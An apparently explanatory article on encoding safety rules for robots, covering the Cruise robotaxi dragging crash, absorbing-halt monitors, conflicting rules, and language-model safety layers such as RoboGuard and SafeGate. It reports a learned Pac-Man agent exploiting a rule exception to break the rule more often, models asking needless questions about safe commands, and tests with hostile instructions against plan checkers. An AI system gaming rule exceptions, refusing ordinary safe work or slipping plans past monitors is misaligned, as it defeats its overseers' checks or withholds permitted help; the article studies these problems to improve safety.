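| 1.78 | It comes to a stop |
| 1.83 | It starts moving again to pull over |
| 5.8 | It detects a mismatch in wheel rotation and starts to stop |
| 8.8 | It comes to rest |

Exponent calculated that a brake command at −0.78 seconds would have avoided the collision, though a reasonable human driver probably could not have reacted in time.

The second movement began with a wrong inference about the impact. The software chose its response by estimating which side of the car had been hit, using tracking data from just before the collision. The pedestrian was low on the ground, and the laser sensors could detect only her raised leg, which was bent out towards the next lane. The software concluded that she had been beside the car and recorded a side impact.

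A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop. For a side impact, the software chose a milder response, an "outermost lane stop", in which the car moves to the edge of the road. The taxi was already in the outermost lane, so it should not have needed to move any farther. But its map had the edge of the lane in the wrong place, and the software did not accept the car's position as a stopping place. The taxi drove on for about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph with the pedestrian underneath.

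The failure to classify her made no difference at this stage, because the collision software treated every non-vehicle object as a possible person. This caution was appropriate, but the software applied it to the wrong location. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed.

The car never recognised that it was dragging someone, although a side camera showed her legs throughout. It stopped because her body resisted its movement and made one rear wheel turn differently from the others. A monitor for vehicle malfunctions detected the difference and triggered a separate fallback. Koopman (2024) notes in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the car might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet.

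Exponent worked from data that Cruise supplied, and Koopman advises readers to assume that the published material shows the company in the best possible light. But the findings on the dragging are damaging to Cruise, which makes them easier to believe. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), filed with US regulators, is consistent with them. Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles and said that with the update, the taxi would have stayed where it was. It estimated that a similar collision, with a risk of serious injury, could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven just over 5 million miles, so it could not have measured this rate on the road and relied on past driving data and simulation instead.

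### Choosing a fallback for the situation

Cruise had a reason to make its cars pull over. Smart Cities Dive reports that people complained about stranded Cruise taxis almost from the start of the service in 2022, and accused the taxis of getting in the way of emergency vehicles. Koopman suspects that such criticism influenced the design. Pulling over solved the problem of blocked streets but made a rarer situation much worse.

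The industry calls the result of such a manoeuvre a "minimal risk condition". Koopman points out that the term only means a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash, and that the risk need not be minimal. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Improperly Respond After a Crash* (2023) describes the opposite risk, that further movement after a crash can increase the risk of injury or cause another crash.

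Comparing the harms of the two possible errors sets the certainty threshold here too. If dragging someone is 1,000 times as bad as blocking the lane, the car should stay put whenever the chance that someone is under or against it is above 0.1%. Just after a car has hit something that may be a person and lost track of it, the chance is far higher. The Cruise software acted on its single best estimate of the point of impact and gave no weight to the chance that the estimate was wrong.

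Waiting would also have given remote staff time to look. Cruise's staff connected to the taxi within 5 seconds of the impact, but it had stood still for only about a twentieth of a second and was already pulling over. Koopman argues that after any detected collision, a car should wait briefly for remote help and move only once the position of every vulnerable person nearby is clear, including anyone under the car. This also requires a monitor with memory, because a pedestrian who was just ahead and then disappeared from the tracking data is probably still close.

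For the hospital robot, a designer might choose fallbacks like these:

| Situation | Effect of stopping on the spot | Fallback | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open corridor, patient ahead | A late delivery | Stop and wait | Distance to the patient |
| Narrow gap beside a patient | Blocks beds and emergency staff | Back out slowly | Clear space behind the robot |
| Contact with something unseen | May leave a person trapped | Stay still and call someone | That contact has occurred |
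| Arm holding a load | Leaves the load hanging | Lower it onto a surface | A clear surface within reach |

The last column also shows the limit of this remedy. Each fallback that involves movement depends on evidence, and the robot often needs a fallback because its evidence is poor. Cruise's car selected its response to fit the situation, but the response was a bad one because the car had misidentified the situation. When the evidence is doubtful, the designer has to select the fallback with the least harmful worst case. After contact with something unseen, that usually means staying still, but in a burning corridor it may mean getting out of the way.

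### A halt that nothing can override

The runtime monitor that Obi and colleagues describe has only one fallback. When it detects a violation, it stops execution and enters an "absorbing" halt state, in which it rejects every later action. It also records the time, the action and the failed condition.

An absorbing halt makes the robot's conduct after a violation very easy to predict, because the planner cannot retry, propose an exception or resume when a later reading looks better. It would have kept the Cruise taxi where it first stopped, if the monitor had counted the impact as a violation.

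A robot in an absorbing halt cannot correct the violation itself. When a nurse starts treating a patient 0.7 metres from the stationary hospital robot, the obvious correction is for the robot to back away by 30 centimetres. Instead, it stays at 0.7 metres until a person intervenes, so the halt prolongs the violation that triggered it.

False alarms also become more disruptive. In the earlier example of a robot that encounters 10,000 people, the classifier raised 547 alarms, of which 498 were false. Staff may hardly notice most alarms if each one only makes the robot pause, but if each one causes an absorbing halt, someone has to restart the robot 547 times. Obi and colleagues tested the monitor on a real robot but report only qualitative results, so there is no figure for how often the robot halted or how many halts were necessary.

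The effect also depends on which actions the monitor can reject. If it blocks only the planner's actions, a walking robot's balance controller keeps running and the robot stays standing, but if it blocks all motor commands, the robot falls over.

A designer could allow a few exceptions, such as opening the gripper or backing away at walking pace or slower, each with its own check. Every exception restores some ability to recover, but it also lets a robot that has already made one mistake move again. The gripper could open only when a person presses a button on the arm, so that the decision comes from someone who can see whose hand is in the gripper.

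## What happens when a rule is vague or two rules conflict?

Even if the hospital robot's sensors are never wrong and its layers always exchange information in time, it can still do the wrong thing because of the rule itself. The rule is vague, because "under treatment" has no sharp beginning or end and a programmer has to choose them. It may also lack an exception, as when a nurse changing a dressing wants the robot to bring supplies right up to her but the rule forbids it to come within a metre of the patient. And it may conflict with another rule, as when the robot can clear the way for an emergency team only by passing a patient too closely. Each of these problems has its own remedies.

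### Choosing a cut-off

The cultural property rule in Arkin's governor applies when the target is close to a cultural landmark. A program cannot evaluate "close" until someone replaces it with a condition that is true or false. The table compares four ways to do this, using invented distances.

| Meaning of "close" | An attack it forbids, perhaps needlessly | An attack it allows |
|---|---|---|
| The target is within 100 m of the site | A precise shot at a vehicle 90 m from a temple | A large bomb 110 m away that damages the temple |
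| The target is within 500 m of the site | Almost any attack in an old town centre | A very large bomb 600 m away that shatters stained glass |
| The weapon would damage the site | A shot that would chip the boundary wall | An attack on mourners that leaves the graves intact |
| The target is within 100 m of a site on an official list | A precise shot 90 m from a listed temple | An attack beside a village shrine that nobody listed |

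All four definitions are reasonable readings of the same word. In Arkin's cemetery scenario, the governor blocked an attack on a funeral, but under the third definition it might have permitted the attack.

The hospital robot's rule has the same problem. If a patient on a drip counts as under treatment, the robot may have to avoid half the ward all day. If only hands-on care counts, a patient with an exposed wound loses protection whenever the nurse steps away.

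The choice can also determine whether a machine is useful. *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies* (Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, 2022) tested rules on a program that had learned to play Pac-Man by trial and error. Pac-Man wins by eating all the food pellets in a maze with two ghosts. If he eats a power pellet, the ghosts become "scared" and he can eat them for extra points, but the researchers forbade this. Sometimes scared ghosts trapped him and he had to eat one. To prevent this, the researchers added a rule against entering danger, which they defined in two ways.

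| Rule against entering danger | Games won out of 1,000 | Ghosts eaten |
|---|---|---|
| None | 907 | about 43 |
| Danger means the squares that hold power pellets | 139 | 0 |
| Danger means whole regions around the power pellets | 0 | 0 |

The wider definition made winning impossible because the regions also contained ordinary food. The narrower one left all the food within reach, but Pac-Man still lost most games, partly because his learned strategy did not account for the new rule. It kept recommending forbidden moves, and he sometimes stood still until a ghost caught him.

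A score can replace the yes-or-no condition. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes a method that nuTonomy used for its self-driving cars, in which each rule has a score for how badly an outcome violates it. If the speed limit is 45 km/h, a yes-or-no rule gives the same score of 1 to a car that reaches 46 km/h for one second and a car that drives at 90 km/h for a minute. If the score is instead the number of seconds spent speeding multiplied by the greatest excess in km/h, the first car scores 1 and the second scores 2,700. A car that has to break the limit will then break it as little as possible.

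A score still needs a threshold, such as the clearance below which passing an obstacle counts as a violation. Censi and colleagues suggest learning such thresholds from data, so that a car adapts to the local driving culture. But learned thresholds would reproduce what people do, whether or not it is right. If visitors usually pass patients at 60 centimetres, a robot that learned its clearance from them would do the same.

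### Exceptions that nobody listed

The nurse who wants supplies brought to her is an exception to the 1-metre rule. A programmer could add "unless the treating nurse has called the robot", but the robot may have just come from an isolation room, so that exception needs its own exception. Rewriting the original rule to include each exception soon makes it unreadable.

Defeasible deontic logic lets the programmer leave the original rule alone and add others that override it. "Defeasible" means that new information can overturn a conclusion. The logic has three kinds of rule:

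- A strict rule holds without exception.
- A defeasible rule holds unless another rule overrides it.
- A defeater only blocks the conclusion of a defeasible rule, which turns a prohibition into a permission.

For the hospital robot, the programmer might write:

- r0 (defeasible): if a patient is under treatment, the robot must not come within 1 metre.
- r1 (defeater): if the treating nurse has called the robot, it may come within 1 metre.
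- r2 (defeasible): if the robot has just left an isolation room, it must not come within 1 metre of any patient.

The programmer also ranks r2 above r1. When the nurse calls, r1 blocks r0 and the robot may approach. If it has come from the isolation room, r2 defeats r1 and the robot must keep away. If r0 were strict, the nurse's call would make no difference.

In this version of the logic, someone has to list which rule beats which. The program does not work out which rule is more specific, even though people often describe this as a specific rule defeating a general one.

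*A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, 2021) puts the logic into a working controller. The supervisor sits in front of the learned strategy, and each time Pac-Man has to move, it does the following:

1. It receives the positions of Pac-Man and the ghosts, along with the moves available, and translates them into logical facts.
2. It adds "counts as" rules, which connect abstract terms to actions. For example, moving north counts as eating a ghost if a scared ghost is within reach to the north.
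3. A theorem prover, a program that derives conclusions from facts and rules, works out which moves the rules forbid or require.
4. The supervisor removes the forbidden moves, and the learned strategy picks the best of the rest.
5. If no move is left, the supervisor picks the "lesser evil" by giving each move a score, the number of rules it complies with minus the number it violates.

Someone has to think of an exception before the logic can represent it. In a version where only the blue ghost was off limits, the supervisor's records showed that Pac-Man could still eat it if both entered a power pellet's square at the same moment. The ghost was not yet scared when the supervisor checked the move, so no rule forbade it, but the game then made the ghost scared and Pac-Man ate it. This happened even though the supervisor had complete information about the rules and the positions.

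This gap was found during a test of 100 games with a poorly trained player. It did not reappear in 1,000 games with a better-trained player, which seldom got into such positions. Testing only the finished system could therefore have missed the gap.

Exceptions can also give a learning system an incentive to break the rule. In another test, Neufeld and colleagues allowed Pac-Man to eat any ghost once he had been forced to eat one. Over 1,000 games he broke the rule 55 times and ate 97 ghosts, compared with about 43 ghosts under the plain rule. They explain that the extra points affected what the program learned, leading it into more positions where it could not avoid eating a ghost.

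### When two rules demand different actions

The hospital robot is in a narrow corridor, with an emergency team coming up behind it. The only alcove deep enough to let them pass is further ahead, beyond a nurse who is changing a patient's dressing. One rule requires the robot to clear the way, and the other forbids it to pass so close to the patient.

In Arkin's governor, one prohibition is enough to block an action, so every such conflict ends with the robot doing nothing. That suits a weapon, but in the corridor it would leave the robot blocking the team.

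In defeasible logic, the programmer can rank the emergency rule above the patient rule. To prove that the robot must drive to the alcove, the theorem prover finds a rule that requires it, collects the applicable rules against it, and checks that a higher-ranked rule defeats each one. Without a ranking, the two rules block each other and the prover can derive neither conclusion. The supervisor treats an action that is neither required nor forbidden as permitted, so the robot would follow its ordinary preferences and might drive past the patient because its delivery was late.

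The supervisor's lesser-evil score has a different weakness, because it counts violations without considering how serious each one is. Suppose again that the robot can either squeeze past a patient or wait in front of a fire exit and arrive late. ETHAN, which ranks plans by their most serious violation, made it wait. Under a plain count, it would squeeze past, because that breaks one rule and waiting breaks two.

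A robot that has to break a rule can still do so in the least harmful way. A contrary-to-duty obligation is a duty that applies only when another is violated, such as "if you have to pass within a metre, drive at no more than 0.3 m/s". Neufeld and colleagues added the rule that if Pac-Man eats a ghost, he must do it while standing still. With this rule, in a recorded position where every move risked eating a ghost, the supervisor recommended only standing still.

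These calculations take longest when no permitted action is left and the robot has to find the lesser evil. On a laptop, finding the lesser evil took 45.6 milliseconds on average, while working out the permitted moves took 1.1 milliseconds. The hospital robot's reactive loop runs every 20 milliseconds, so this method belongs in the executive or the planner.

There is also little evidence on real conflicts. The 2021 tests contained prohibitions but no obligations, so no rule required a move that another rule forbade. Later work trains the rules into the agent instead of filtering its moves. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan penalise violations during training in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (2024), and report success with exceptions, contrary-to-duty obligations and duties that depend on time. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement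 Learning Agents* (2025) sets aside conflicts between norms for now.

### A small rulebook

A rulebook, in the sense of Censi and colleagues, is a set of scored rules with an order of priority. The order may be incomplete. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule on which x scores worse, there is a higher-ranked rule on which x scores better:

for every r with r(x) > r(y), there is some r′ ranked above r with r′(x) < r′(y)

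No option is ever ruled out as impermissible, so the robot always has something to choose, even when every outcome is bad.

In the narrow corridor, suppose there is also a shallow recess before the patient, where the team could squeeze past the robot with some delay. The robot then has four options, with invented scores:

| Option | Team's delay (s) | Intrusion into the 1-metre margin (m) | Delivery's lateness (s) |
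|---|---|---|---|
| Stay put | 30 | 0 | 60 |
| Pull into the shallow recess | 10 | 0.1 | 40 |
| Drive to the alcove along the far wall | 0 | 0.3 | 20 |
| Drive straight to the alcove | 0 | 0.5 | 15 |

Avoiding lateness has the lowest priority. The robot drives to the alcove along the far wall if the team ranks above the patient, and stays where it is if the patient ranks higher.

If nobody has ranked the team against the patient, the rulebook eliminates only the straight route, which intrudes further than the far-wall route without saving the team any time. It can't decide among the other three options, because whichever of any two does better on one rule does worse on the other, and adding lower-ranked rules would not help.

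Censi and colleagues consider incomplete rankings useful because they leave open details that nobody needs to prescribe. But a car's planner has to choose one path, so its developers add rankings until the order is complete. Similarly, if the hospital does not decide whether the emergency team or the patient has priority, a programmer at the robot's manufacturer will have to.

Neither ranking ever selects the shallow recess, although many people would probably consider it a sensible compromise. To make it available, the designer can give the two rules equal rank and merge them into a weighted sum:

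score = delay + c × intrusion

When c is 100, ten centimetres of intrusion count as much as ten seconds of delay. Staying put then scores 30, the recess 20 and the far wall 30, so the robot pulls into the recess, which has the lowest score. It would choose the recess for any c between 50 and 200. Below 50 it would drive to the far wall, and above 200 it would stay put.

With a strict ranking, the designer doesn't have to choose a weight, but the results can be absurd. If the patient ranks first, the robot would hold up the team for 30 seconds rather than intrude by one centimetre. The designer could reduce this problem by ignoring intrusions below a threshold, for example 10 centimetres, but that adds another cut-off.

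Censi and colleagues showed how much a ranking can matter by giving a car's planner false data in which two vehicles appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane. The car was travelling at 9.5 m/s and could brake at no more than 3.5 m/s², so it needed nearly 13 metres to stop. When all collisions counted equally, the planner steered the car into the opposite lane, where it had more room to brake and would crash at a lower speed. When collisions that were the car's own fault ranked above the others, the car stayed in its lane and had a faster collision with the vehicle that was driving against the traffic.

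They estimate that fully covering the traffic rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200 rules, including "do not scare farm animals". That makes 19,900 pairs that might conflict. Sorting the rules into a dozen priority groups, as they suggest, reduces the task to 66 comparisons between groups, plus any conflicts within a group. They put human safety at the top, regard the rest of the order as open to discussion, and argue that public regulation, rather than engineers, should settle the important priorities.

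### Can moral judgement be written down at all?

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser, writing about autonomous weapons, argue that moral judgement cannot be codified. On this view, someone who lacked moral judgement could not act rightly in every situation just by following a list of rules, however the rules were ranked. A nurse who understands why the robot should keep away from patients can recognise when the reason does not apply, but a robot with only the rule cannot. Any exception a programmer adds is another rule with the same limitation. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser also argue that even a machine that always did the right thing would not do it for the right reasons.

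Sparrow (2021), in *Why machines cannot be moral*, likewise argues that attempts to build ethics into machines rest on a flawed understanding of ethics.

The argument about codification does not show that a robot with rules behaves worse than one without them. It is persuasive as a claim about every possible situation, and the power pellet example showed how easily rules can miss a case even in a small game. Dennis and Fisher accept in their 2018 survey that, without an agreed theory of morality, systems like these can at best be right most of the time. Whether that is good enough depends on how bad the remaining errors are, and an armed robot's errors can be fatal.

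The argument that a robot has no moral reasons for what it does matters less for a delivery robot. Few people would object that a lift door has no moral reasons for reopening when it touches someone. The argument matters more for a robot that kills, if people are owed a considered judgement before someone kills them. That claim is about respect rather than error rates.

Another response is to learn from cases, since people who cannot state a rule may still agree about examples. Dennis and Fisher describe GenEth, a system in which ethicists judge specific dilemmas and software infers from their judgements when one duty outweighs another. For example, it infers how much loss of privacy is acceptable for a given gain in patient safety. Nobody has to write the weights by hand, but the ethicists still decide which features to score, and the software has to extend their judgements to cases they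 never considered.

### Matthias's criticism of the governor

*Algorithmic moral control of war robots* (Matthias, 2011) objects to the idea of an ethical governor itself. It argues that effective control is impossible in Arkin's design because the robot's designer and operator have interests that clash with the governor. The military wants to win, and restraint may sometimes favour the enemy, whereas nobody running a steam engine had a reason to defeat its governor.

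"Impossible" seems too strong, since armies sometimes bind themselves to rules, but the clash of interests is real and also arises outside war. A hospital manager under pressure to speed up deliveries could cut the robot's margin from 1 metre to half a metre, and the governor would enforce the new figure just as reliably. This is a good reason to give control of the rules to someone who does not benefit from relaxing them.

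Matthias also argues that the governor metaphor treats ethics as correcting deviations from a known right action, and leaves out conscience and dissent. The first criticism applies more to the name than to Arkin's program, which tests actions against prohibitions and needs no model of the right action. The point about dissent is harder to answer, because a soldier can refuse an order that breaks no written rule, while the governor permits any attack that passes all its tests.

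In *Wir müssten schon über ein alternatives Universum reden*, an interview by Reisener and Lehr (2012), Matthias gives an example of conflicting rules from the Kosovo war, which Arkin had quoted in a book. One rule protects civilians and civilian objects from attack. The other makes enemy aircraft flying over enemy territory legitimate targets. Matthias says the second rule would include airliners, so the rules contradict each other and cannot serve as binding instructions.

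Arkin's governor could resolve this contradiction if the program contained the first rule as a prohibition and the second as an obligation, because the prohibition would block the attack. Matthias's stronger complaint is about who writes and checks such rules, which a better logic would not change. He says military officials draw them up in secret, and calls for public code, democratic approval and independent designers.

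### Keeping the task narrow

Arkin proposes avoiding most of the difficulty of codifying morality by limiting the robot to a narrow task, such as clearing a building. The programmers then have fewer vague terms to define and fewer possible conflicts between rules to resolve.

Pac-Man is a useful test of this reply because few tasks are narrower. The maze measures 20 by 11 squares, and the supervisor receives every position exactly. This let Neufeld and colleagues prove that Pac-Man can run out of permitted moves only between two scared ghosts or in a dead end. Nobody could prove anything similar about a whole city. But the proof covered only moves that counted as eating a ghost under the rules, so it did not rule out the accident with the power pellet.

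Real tasks also have vaguer limits than games. A robot that clears a building may meet a family hiding in the basement, or follow someone into the street. Something then has to detect that the situation is outside the robot's task, and "outside the task" is also vague. Even if the hospital robot only made corridor deliveries, it could still meet emergency teams there. The reply works best where people can control what enters the robot's surroundings, as in a fenced factory cell, and less well on a ward or a battlefield.

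### Asking a person

The other common response is to let a person decide the difficult cases. Some decisions should be left to that person even if the robot could make them, because the choice is theirs. Dennis and Fisher suggest that a home-support robot might check that a smoker understands the risks, and then let them smoke.

Asking takes time, though. Suppose the emergency team is 30 metres behind the hospital robot and running at 3 m/s, so it will reach the robot in 10 seconds. The robot needs 7 seconds to reach the alcove 6 metres ahead, including speeding up and braking, which leaves a nurse 3 seconds to read the question and answer it. If she takes 15 seconds, the robot reaches the alcove after 22 seconds, delaying the team by 12 seconds.

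Referring the conflict to a person does not remove the need to rank the rules, because the robot still has to do something while it waits for the answer. If it stands still, it puts the patient rule first and blocks the team, and if it starts moving, it puts the team first. The designer has to choose one of these defaults.

Whether to ask depends on how much better the person's decision is likely to be. Let p be the chance that the robot chooses wrongly, q the chance that the person does, C the cost of a wrong choice, c the cost of each second of delay and t the waiting time. Asking is worthwhile when

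(p − q) × C > c × t

Suppose the robot is wrong in 10% of conflicts and the nurse in 2%, and a wrong choice does 100 units of harm. Asking the nurse then prevents 8 units of harm on average. If each second of delay does 1 unit of harm, the robot can wait up to 8 seconds before the delay outweighs the benefit. If each second does 10 units, because someone's heart has stopped, the limit is 0.8 seconds, which is too short for a person to answer.

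Matthias makes a similar point about weapons. He describes a robot that locates an attacker from the flash of a gun and returns fire within the same tenth of a second. By the time a person had approved the shot, the attacker would have moved. He argues this rather than measuring it, and his example is a weapon designed for speed. A designer could instead conclude that such a weapon should not exist. Matthias adds that a person's presence guarantees little if the situation gives them no reason to contradict the machine.

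Staff can avoid the delay by deciding in advance. The ward could agree that emergency teams take priority over the 1-metre rule, provided the robot passes slowly and keeps to the far wall. A nurse would then have to answer only when the agreement did not cover a conflict, and staff would still need to choose what the robot does while it waits for an answer.

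## Can a language model interpret the rules for the robot?

The staff of a ward could write their agreement about emergency teams as a sentence: "Make way for an emergency team, even if you have to pass close to a patient, but go slowly and keep to the far wall." With the methods described so far, a programmer has to turn this sentence into conditions on distances and labels. The newer proposal is to keep the sentence and use a language model to determine what it requires in the current scene.

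Using a language model to interpret the rules is attractive because robots that take open-ended instructions need so many of them. In their September 2026 review, Sinha and colleagues use the term semantic safety for common-sense constraints, such as not serving peanuts to someone who is allergic to them and not leaving a blanket on a space heater. They consider it infeasible to list every such constraint, and a robot can seldom infer them from geometry alone. A language model has learned from extensive text about allergies and heaters, so it may apply a rule that nobody wrote for the robot.

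Designs differ in how much they leave to the model. The model can judge each task itself, translate the rules into formulas that other software enforces, or list a task's hazards so that fixed code can decide.

### A constitution in the prompt

AutoRT, which Google DeepMind presented in January 2024, ran a fleet of robots in office buildings to collect training data. A language model proposed the tasks, so the developers gave it a "robot constitution", a list of rules in ordinary English. Some rules adapted Asimov's laws, such as the one against injuring a human. Others excluded tasks that involved people, animals or sharp objects, or tasks that needed more than the robot's one arm. AutoRT worked in a cycle:

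1. The robot drove to a new spot, where a vision-language model described the scene.
2. A language model with the constitution in its prompt proposed tasks for the objects there.
3. A language model checked each task against the constitution and the robot's abilities. It sorted the tasks into those the robot could do alone, those that needed a person's help, and those to reject.
4. The robot attempted one of the remaining tasks.

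Anyone can edit such a constitution in a minute, but a prompt only influences what the model produces. AutoRT's constitution had no further effect once the robot started to move, so the system also had conventional safeguards. The arms stopped if the force on their joints grew too high, and a supervisor with an off switch kept every robot in view. Because these safeguards were in place, the fleet's safety record is weak evidence that the constitution works.

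Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, had a model write the rules too, using images of real scenes and hospital injury reports. An automatic process then amended the rules to make them more nuanced. In a hypothetical case, a rule against leaving objects on a corridor floor might gain an exception for wet-floor signs. In defeasible logic, a person has to think of each exception. A model can propose far more, though it can still overlook one.

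The team compared constitutions of different lengths by how often the model's verdicts matched people's views of what a robot should do. With the best generated constitution, the verdicts matched 84.3% of the time, more often than with constitutions written by people or with no constitution.

### Rules translated into formulas

RoboGuard, which Zachary Ravichandran and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses a language model to interpret the rules but not to enforce them. The model writes formulas in temporal logic, which adds terms such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. On the hospital ward, the method would work like this:

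1. Staff write general rules once, such as "do not disturb patients under treatment".
2. Before a delivery, a language model receives these rules and the robot's map, which is labelled with places, objects and people.
3. The map shows a patient under treatment in the main corridor, so the model writes G ¬main_corridor. G means "always" and ¬ means "not", so the robot must never enter that corridor.
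4. The planner, which may be another language model, proposes going through the main corridor to bed 7.
5. A synthesis algorithm looks for a plan that satisfies every formula and departs from the proposal as little as possible. Here it could send the robot through the service corridor.

The algorithm tests the plan's steps and ignores any reasons the planner gives for them, so a planner cannot get a forbidden route approved by describing it differently. In its developers' tests with hostile instructions, RoboGuard reduced the share of unsafe plans carried out from 92% to below 2.5%.

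The algorithm's guarantee covers only the formulas. If the model names the wrong corridor, the algorithm closes it. If the map omits the patient, nothing prompts the model to write a formula. Like other approvals, the formulas go out of date.

### A contract for each task

The third design is SafeGate, the system by Obi and colleagues whose monitor ends in an absorbing halt. When someone gives the robot a command, such as "bring the bottle from the fridge to the person in the bedroom," SafeGate uses a language model to find hazards before the robot has a plan. It then applies fixed rules to decide whether to accept the command.

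1. The language model examines the command alone, then with a description of the surroundings, then with what is known about the person. Each time it looks for four kinds of hazard: physical, psychological, operational (the task exceeds the robot's abilities) and consequential (the result is dangerous later). This makes 12 combinations.
2. For each hazard, the model records how severe it is and whether the robot could prevent it. It also lists missing facts, such as what the bottle contains, and marks the critical ones.
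3. The system matches each hazard to a template from a library that people wrote, and fills in the objects and people concerned.
4. A gate applies its rules in a fixed order. It rejects the command if a severe hazard cannot be prevented. It asks a question if a critical fact is missing, or if it is unclear whether a severe hazard can be prevented. If a hazard has no template, it asks the user to create one. Otherwise it authorises the command.
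5. The system combines the conditions in the matched templates into a contract, which the planner receives as text.
6. A verifier tests the finished plan against the contract, and a monitor tests the robot's actions during execution.

For a hot drink, the contract might require the robot to keep the cup upright throughout, hand it over only if the person is awake, and stop if a child comes within reach.

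The gate always makes the same decision from the same input and records which rules led to it. However, the language model supplies the hazards, their severity and the missing facts. The gate authorises whatever is left, so a hazard that the model overlooks has the same effect as no hazard.

Obi and colleagues tested SafeGate on 230 synthetic commands. Of these, 100 were unsafe, 83 were safe, and most of the rest were ambiguous, meaning that the right response was to ask for more information. They compared SafeGate with two language models that judged the commands directly and with two systems that apply constraints, RoboGuard and SELP. SELP extracts constraints from the text of the command. SafeGate, RoboGuard and SELP all ran on GPT-4o.

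| System | Safe commands approved | Unsafe commands approved | Ambiguous commands that led to a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 92.8% | 0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-4o alone | 51.8% | 0% | 91.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash alone | 12.0% | 0% | 71.7% |
| SELP | 85.5% | 26.0% | Cannot ask |
| RoboGuard | 74.7% | 39.0% | Cannot ask |

The two language models approved no unsafe commands either, so SafeGate's extra structure mainly prevented needless questions. GPT-4o asked questions about 48% of the safe commands, Gemini about 80% of them and SafeGate about 5%. Both models are old as of October 2026, and newer ones might ask fewer needless questions without any added structure.

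SafeGate did worst of the three on ambiguous commands, asking about only 28% of them. Obi and colleagues say it authorised those it could resolve by structured reasoning. But asking was the right response according to the benchmark's own labels. A robot that acts on a confident guess about what is in a bottle may be more dangerous than one that asks too often.

The finding that SafeGate approved no unsafe commands also has a margin of error. If its true approval rate for unsafe commands were 3%, it would still have about a 5% chance of approving none in a test of 100. The same team built SafeGate, assembled the benchmark and wrote the first templates, so the templates may suit these commands unusually well.

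RoboGuard's poor result may partly reflect the test, which applied a prewritten set of rules to each command. RoboGuard is designed to correct plans, and its score depends on which rules it receives. The test still exposes a gap, because a command such as "Bring the bottle to the person" breaks no rule but can be dangerous because of what nobody has specified. RoboGuard authorised 15 of the 21 commands that SafeGate asked about.

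In a household simulator, SafeGate blocked all 30 tasks it received, while RoboGuard authorised 28. All 30 tasks were hazardous, so a system that refused everything would also have had a perfect score.

### Laboratory rules as monitors

Chemistry laboratories are a good place to test translation because their manuals and procedures already contain written safety rules. In *LabGuard*, Yang, Ji and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to turn such rules into monitors, so that no language model runs while the robot works.

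One rule for hydrochloric acid is "Do not mix with sodium hypochlorite during operations." The model turns it into a form with six fields:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Type of constraint | Chemical incompatibility |
| Substances | Hydrochloric acid, sodium hypochlorite |
| Actions it applies to | Pour, transfer, mix |
| Condition | The destination container must not already hold an incompatible substance |
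| Severity | High |
| Response | Block |

A compiler uses the type to select a ready-made checking program and fills in the other fields. It rejects any form that fits none of its programs. During the experiment, the monitor switches on whenever the robot is about to pour, transfer or mix. It checks the container's contents and passes, changes or blocks the action.

The team reworded 203 rules to make 812 training examples. When the model translated rules from a type of source it had not trained on, it was fairly good at identifying the actions a rule applies to (79.4 out of 100 on F1, a score lowered by both missed and extra answers), but it reproduced the exact condition only 23.1% of the time. Yang and colleagues explain that the monitors were still useful because, once a monitor switches on for the right actions, its fixed program can do much of the remaining work.

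They also report that unsafe events fell from 39.5% with monitors built from an untrained model's translations to 23.8% with monitors built from LabGuard's. This drop measures the value of better translation, not the effect of adding monitors.

In a test on 100 scripted scenarios, 70 of them unsafe, monitors built from simple text-matching caught 34 of the unsafe ones, LabGuard's caught 41, and monitors built from the forms that human annotators agreed were correct caught 54. Translation errors therefore account for 13 of LabGuard's 29 misses. The other 16 involved hazards, such as reactions that release heat, for which the library had no checking program, so a better language model would not have caught them.

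Yang and colleagues also ran the full safety layer, which includes fixed limits on the arm's position and speed, in a simulated pouring task designed to provoke accidents. Violations fell from 2.8 to 0.6 per attempt, and the success rate rose from 10% to 40%. The fixed limits alone cut violations to 0.9, so most of the improvement in this task came from ordinary limits on motion.

All of the tests ran in a simulator that kept an exact record of what each container held. A real robot would have to work out whether the clear liquid in a flask is water or acid.

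### What the ASIMOV benchmarks measure

Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmarks test whether a model can recognise that something is unsafe. In one part of the original 2025 version, according to the TensorFlow dataset catalogue, each example combines an image, a context and an instruction. The developers altered real images to include something undesirable, then generated acceptable and unacceptable instructions for a robot, which the model must tell apart.

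Later tests added video. In an example on a Google DeepMind page, *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, a model processes a video of a child near an electrical outlet. It identifies electric shock as the risk and gives 3.5 seconds as the last moment to intervene.

ASIMOV-Agentic, announced in July 2026 with Gemini Robotics 2, tests a model that directs a robot by issuing calls to other software. According to Parada, it measures whether the model can refuse unsafe calls, predict whether a task is possible, and ask a person for help when uncertain. These tasks resemble a normative layer's work more than labelling pictures does. The announcement gives no scores for ASIMOV-Agentic.

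Google has published scores for two other safety tests of Gemini Robotics ER 2, the reasoning model in that system. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) presents them in a chart. The figures below come from *Gemini Robotics 2* (Utomo, 2026), a post on a software company's blog that copied them from Google.

| Model | Following safety instructions | Detecting people within 1 metre |
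|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | 47.2% | 51.1% |
| Gemini Robotics ER 2 | 97.9% | 93.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.4% | 83.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 95.9% | 77.1% |

ER 1.6 dates from April 2026, so the improvement took about four months. ER 1.6 scored far below the two general-purpose models, which shows that specialised training for robots does not by itself make a model safer. Google ran the comparison itself, which is a reason for some caution about the ranking.

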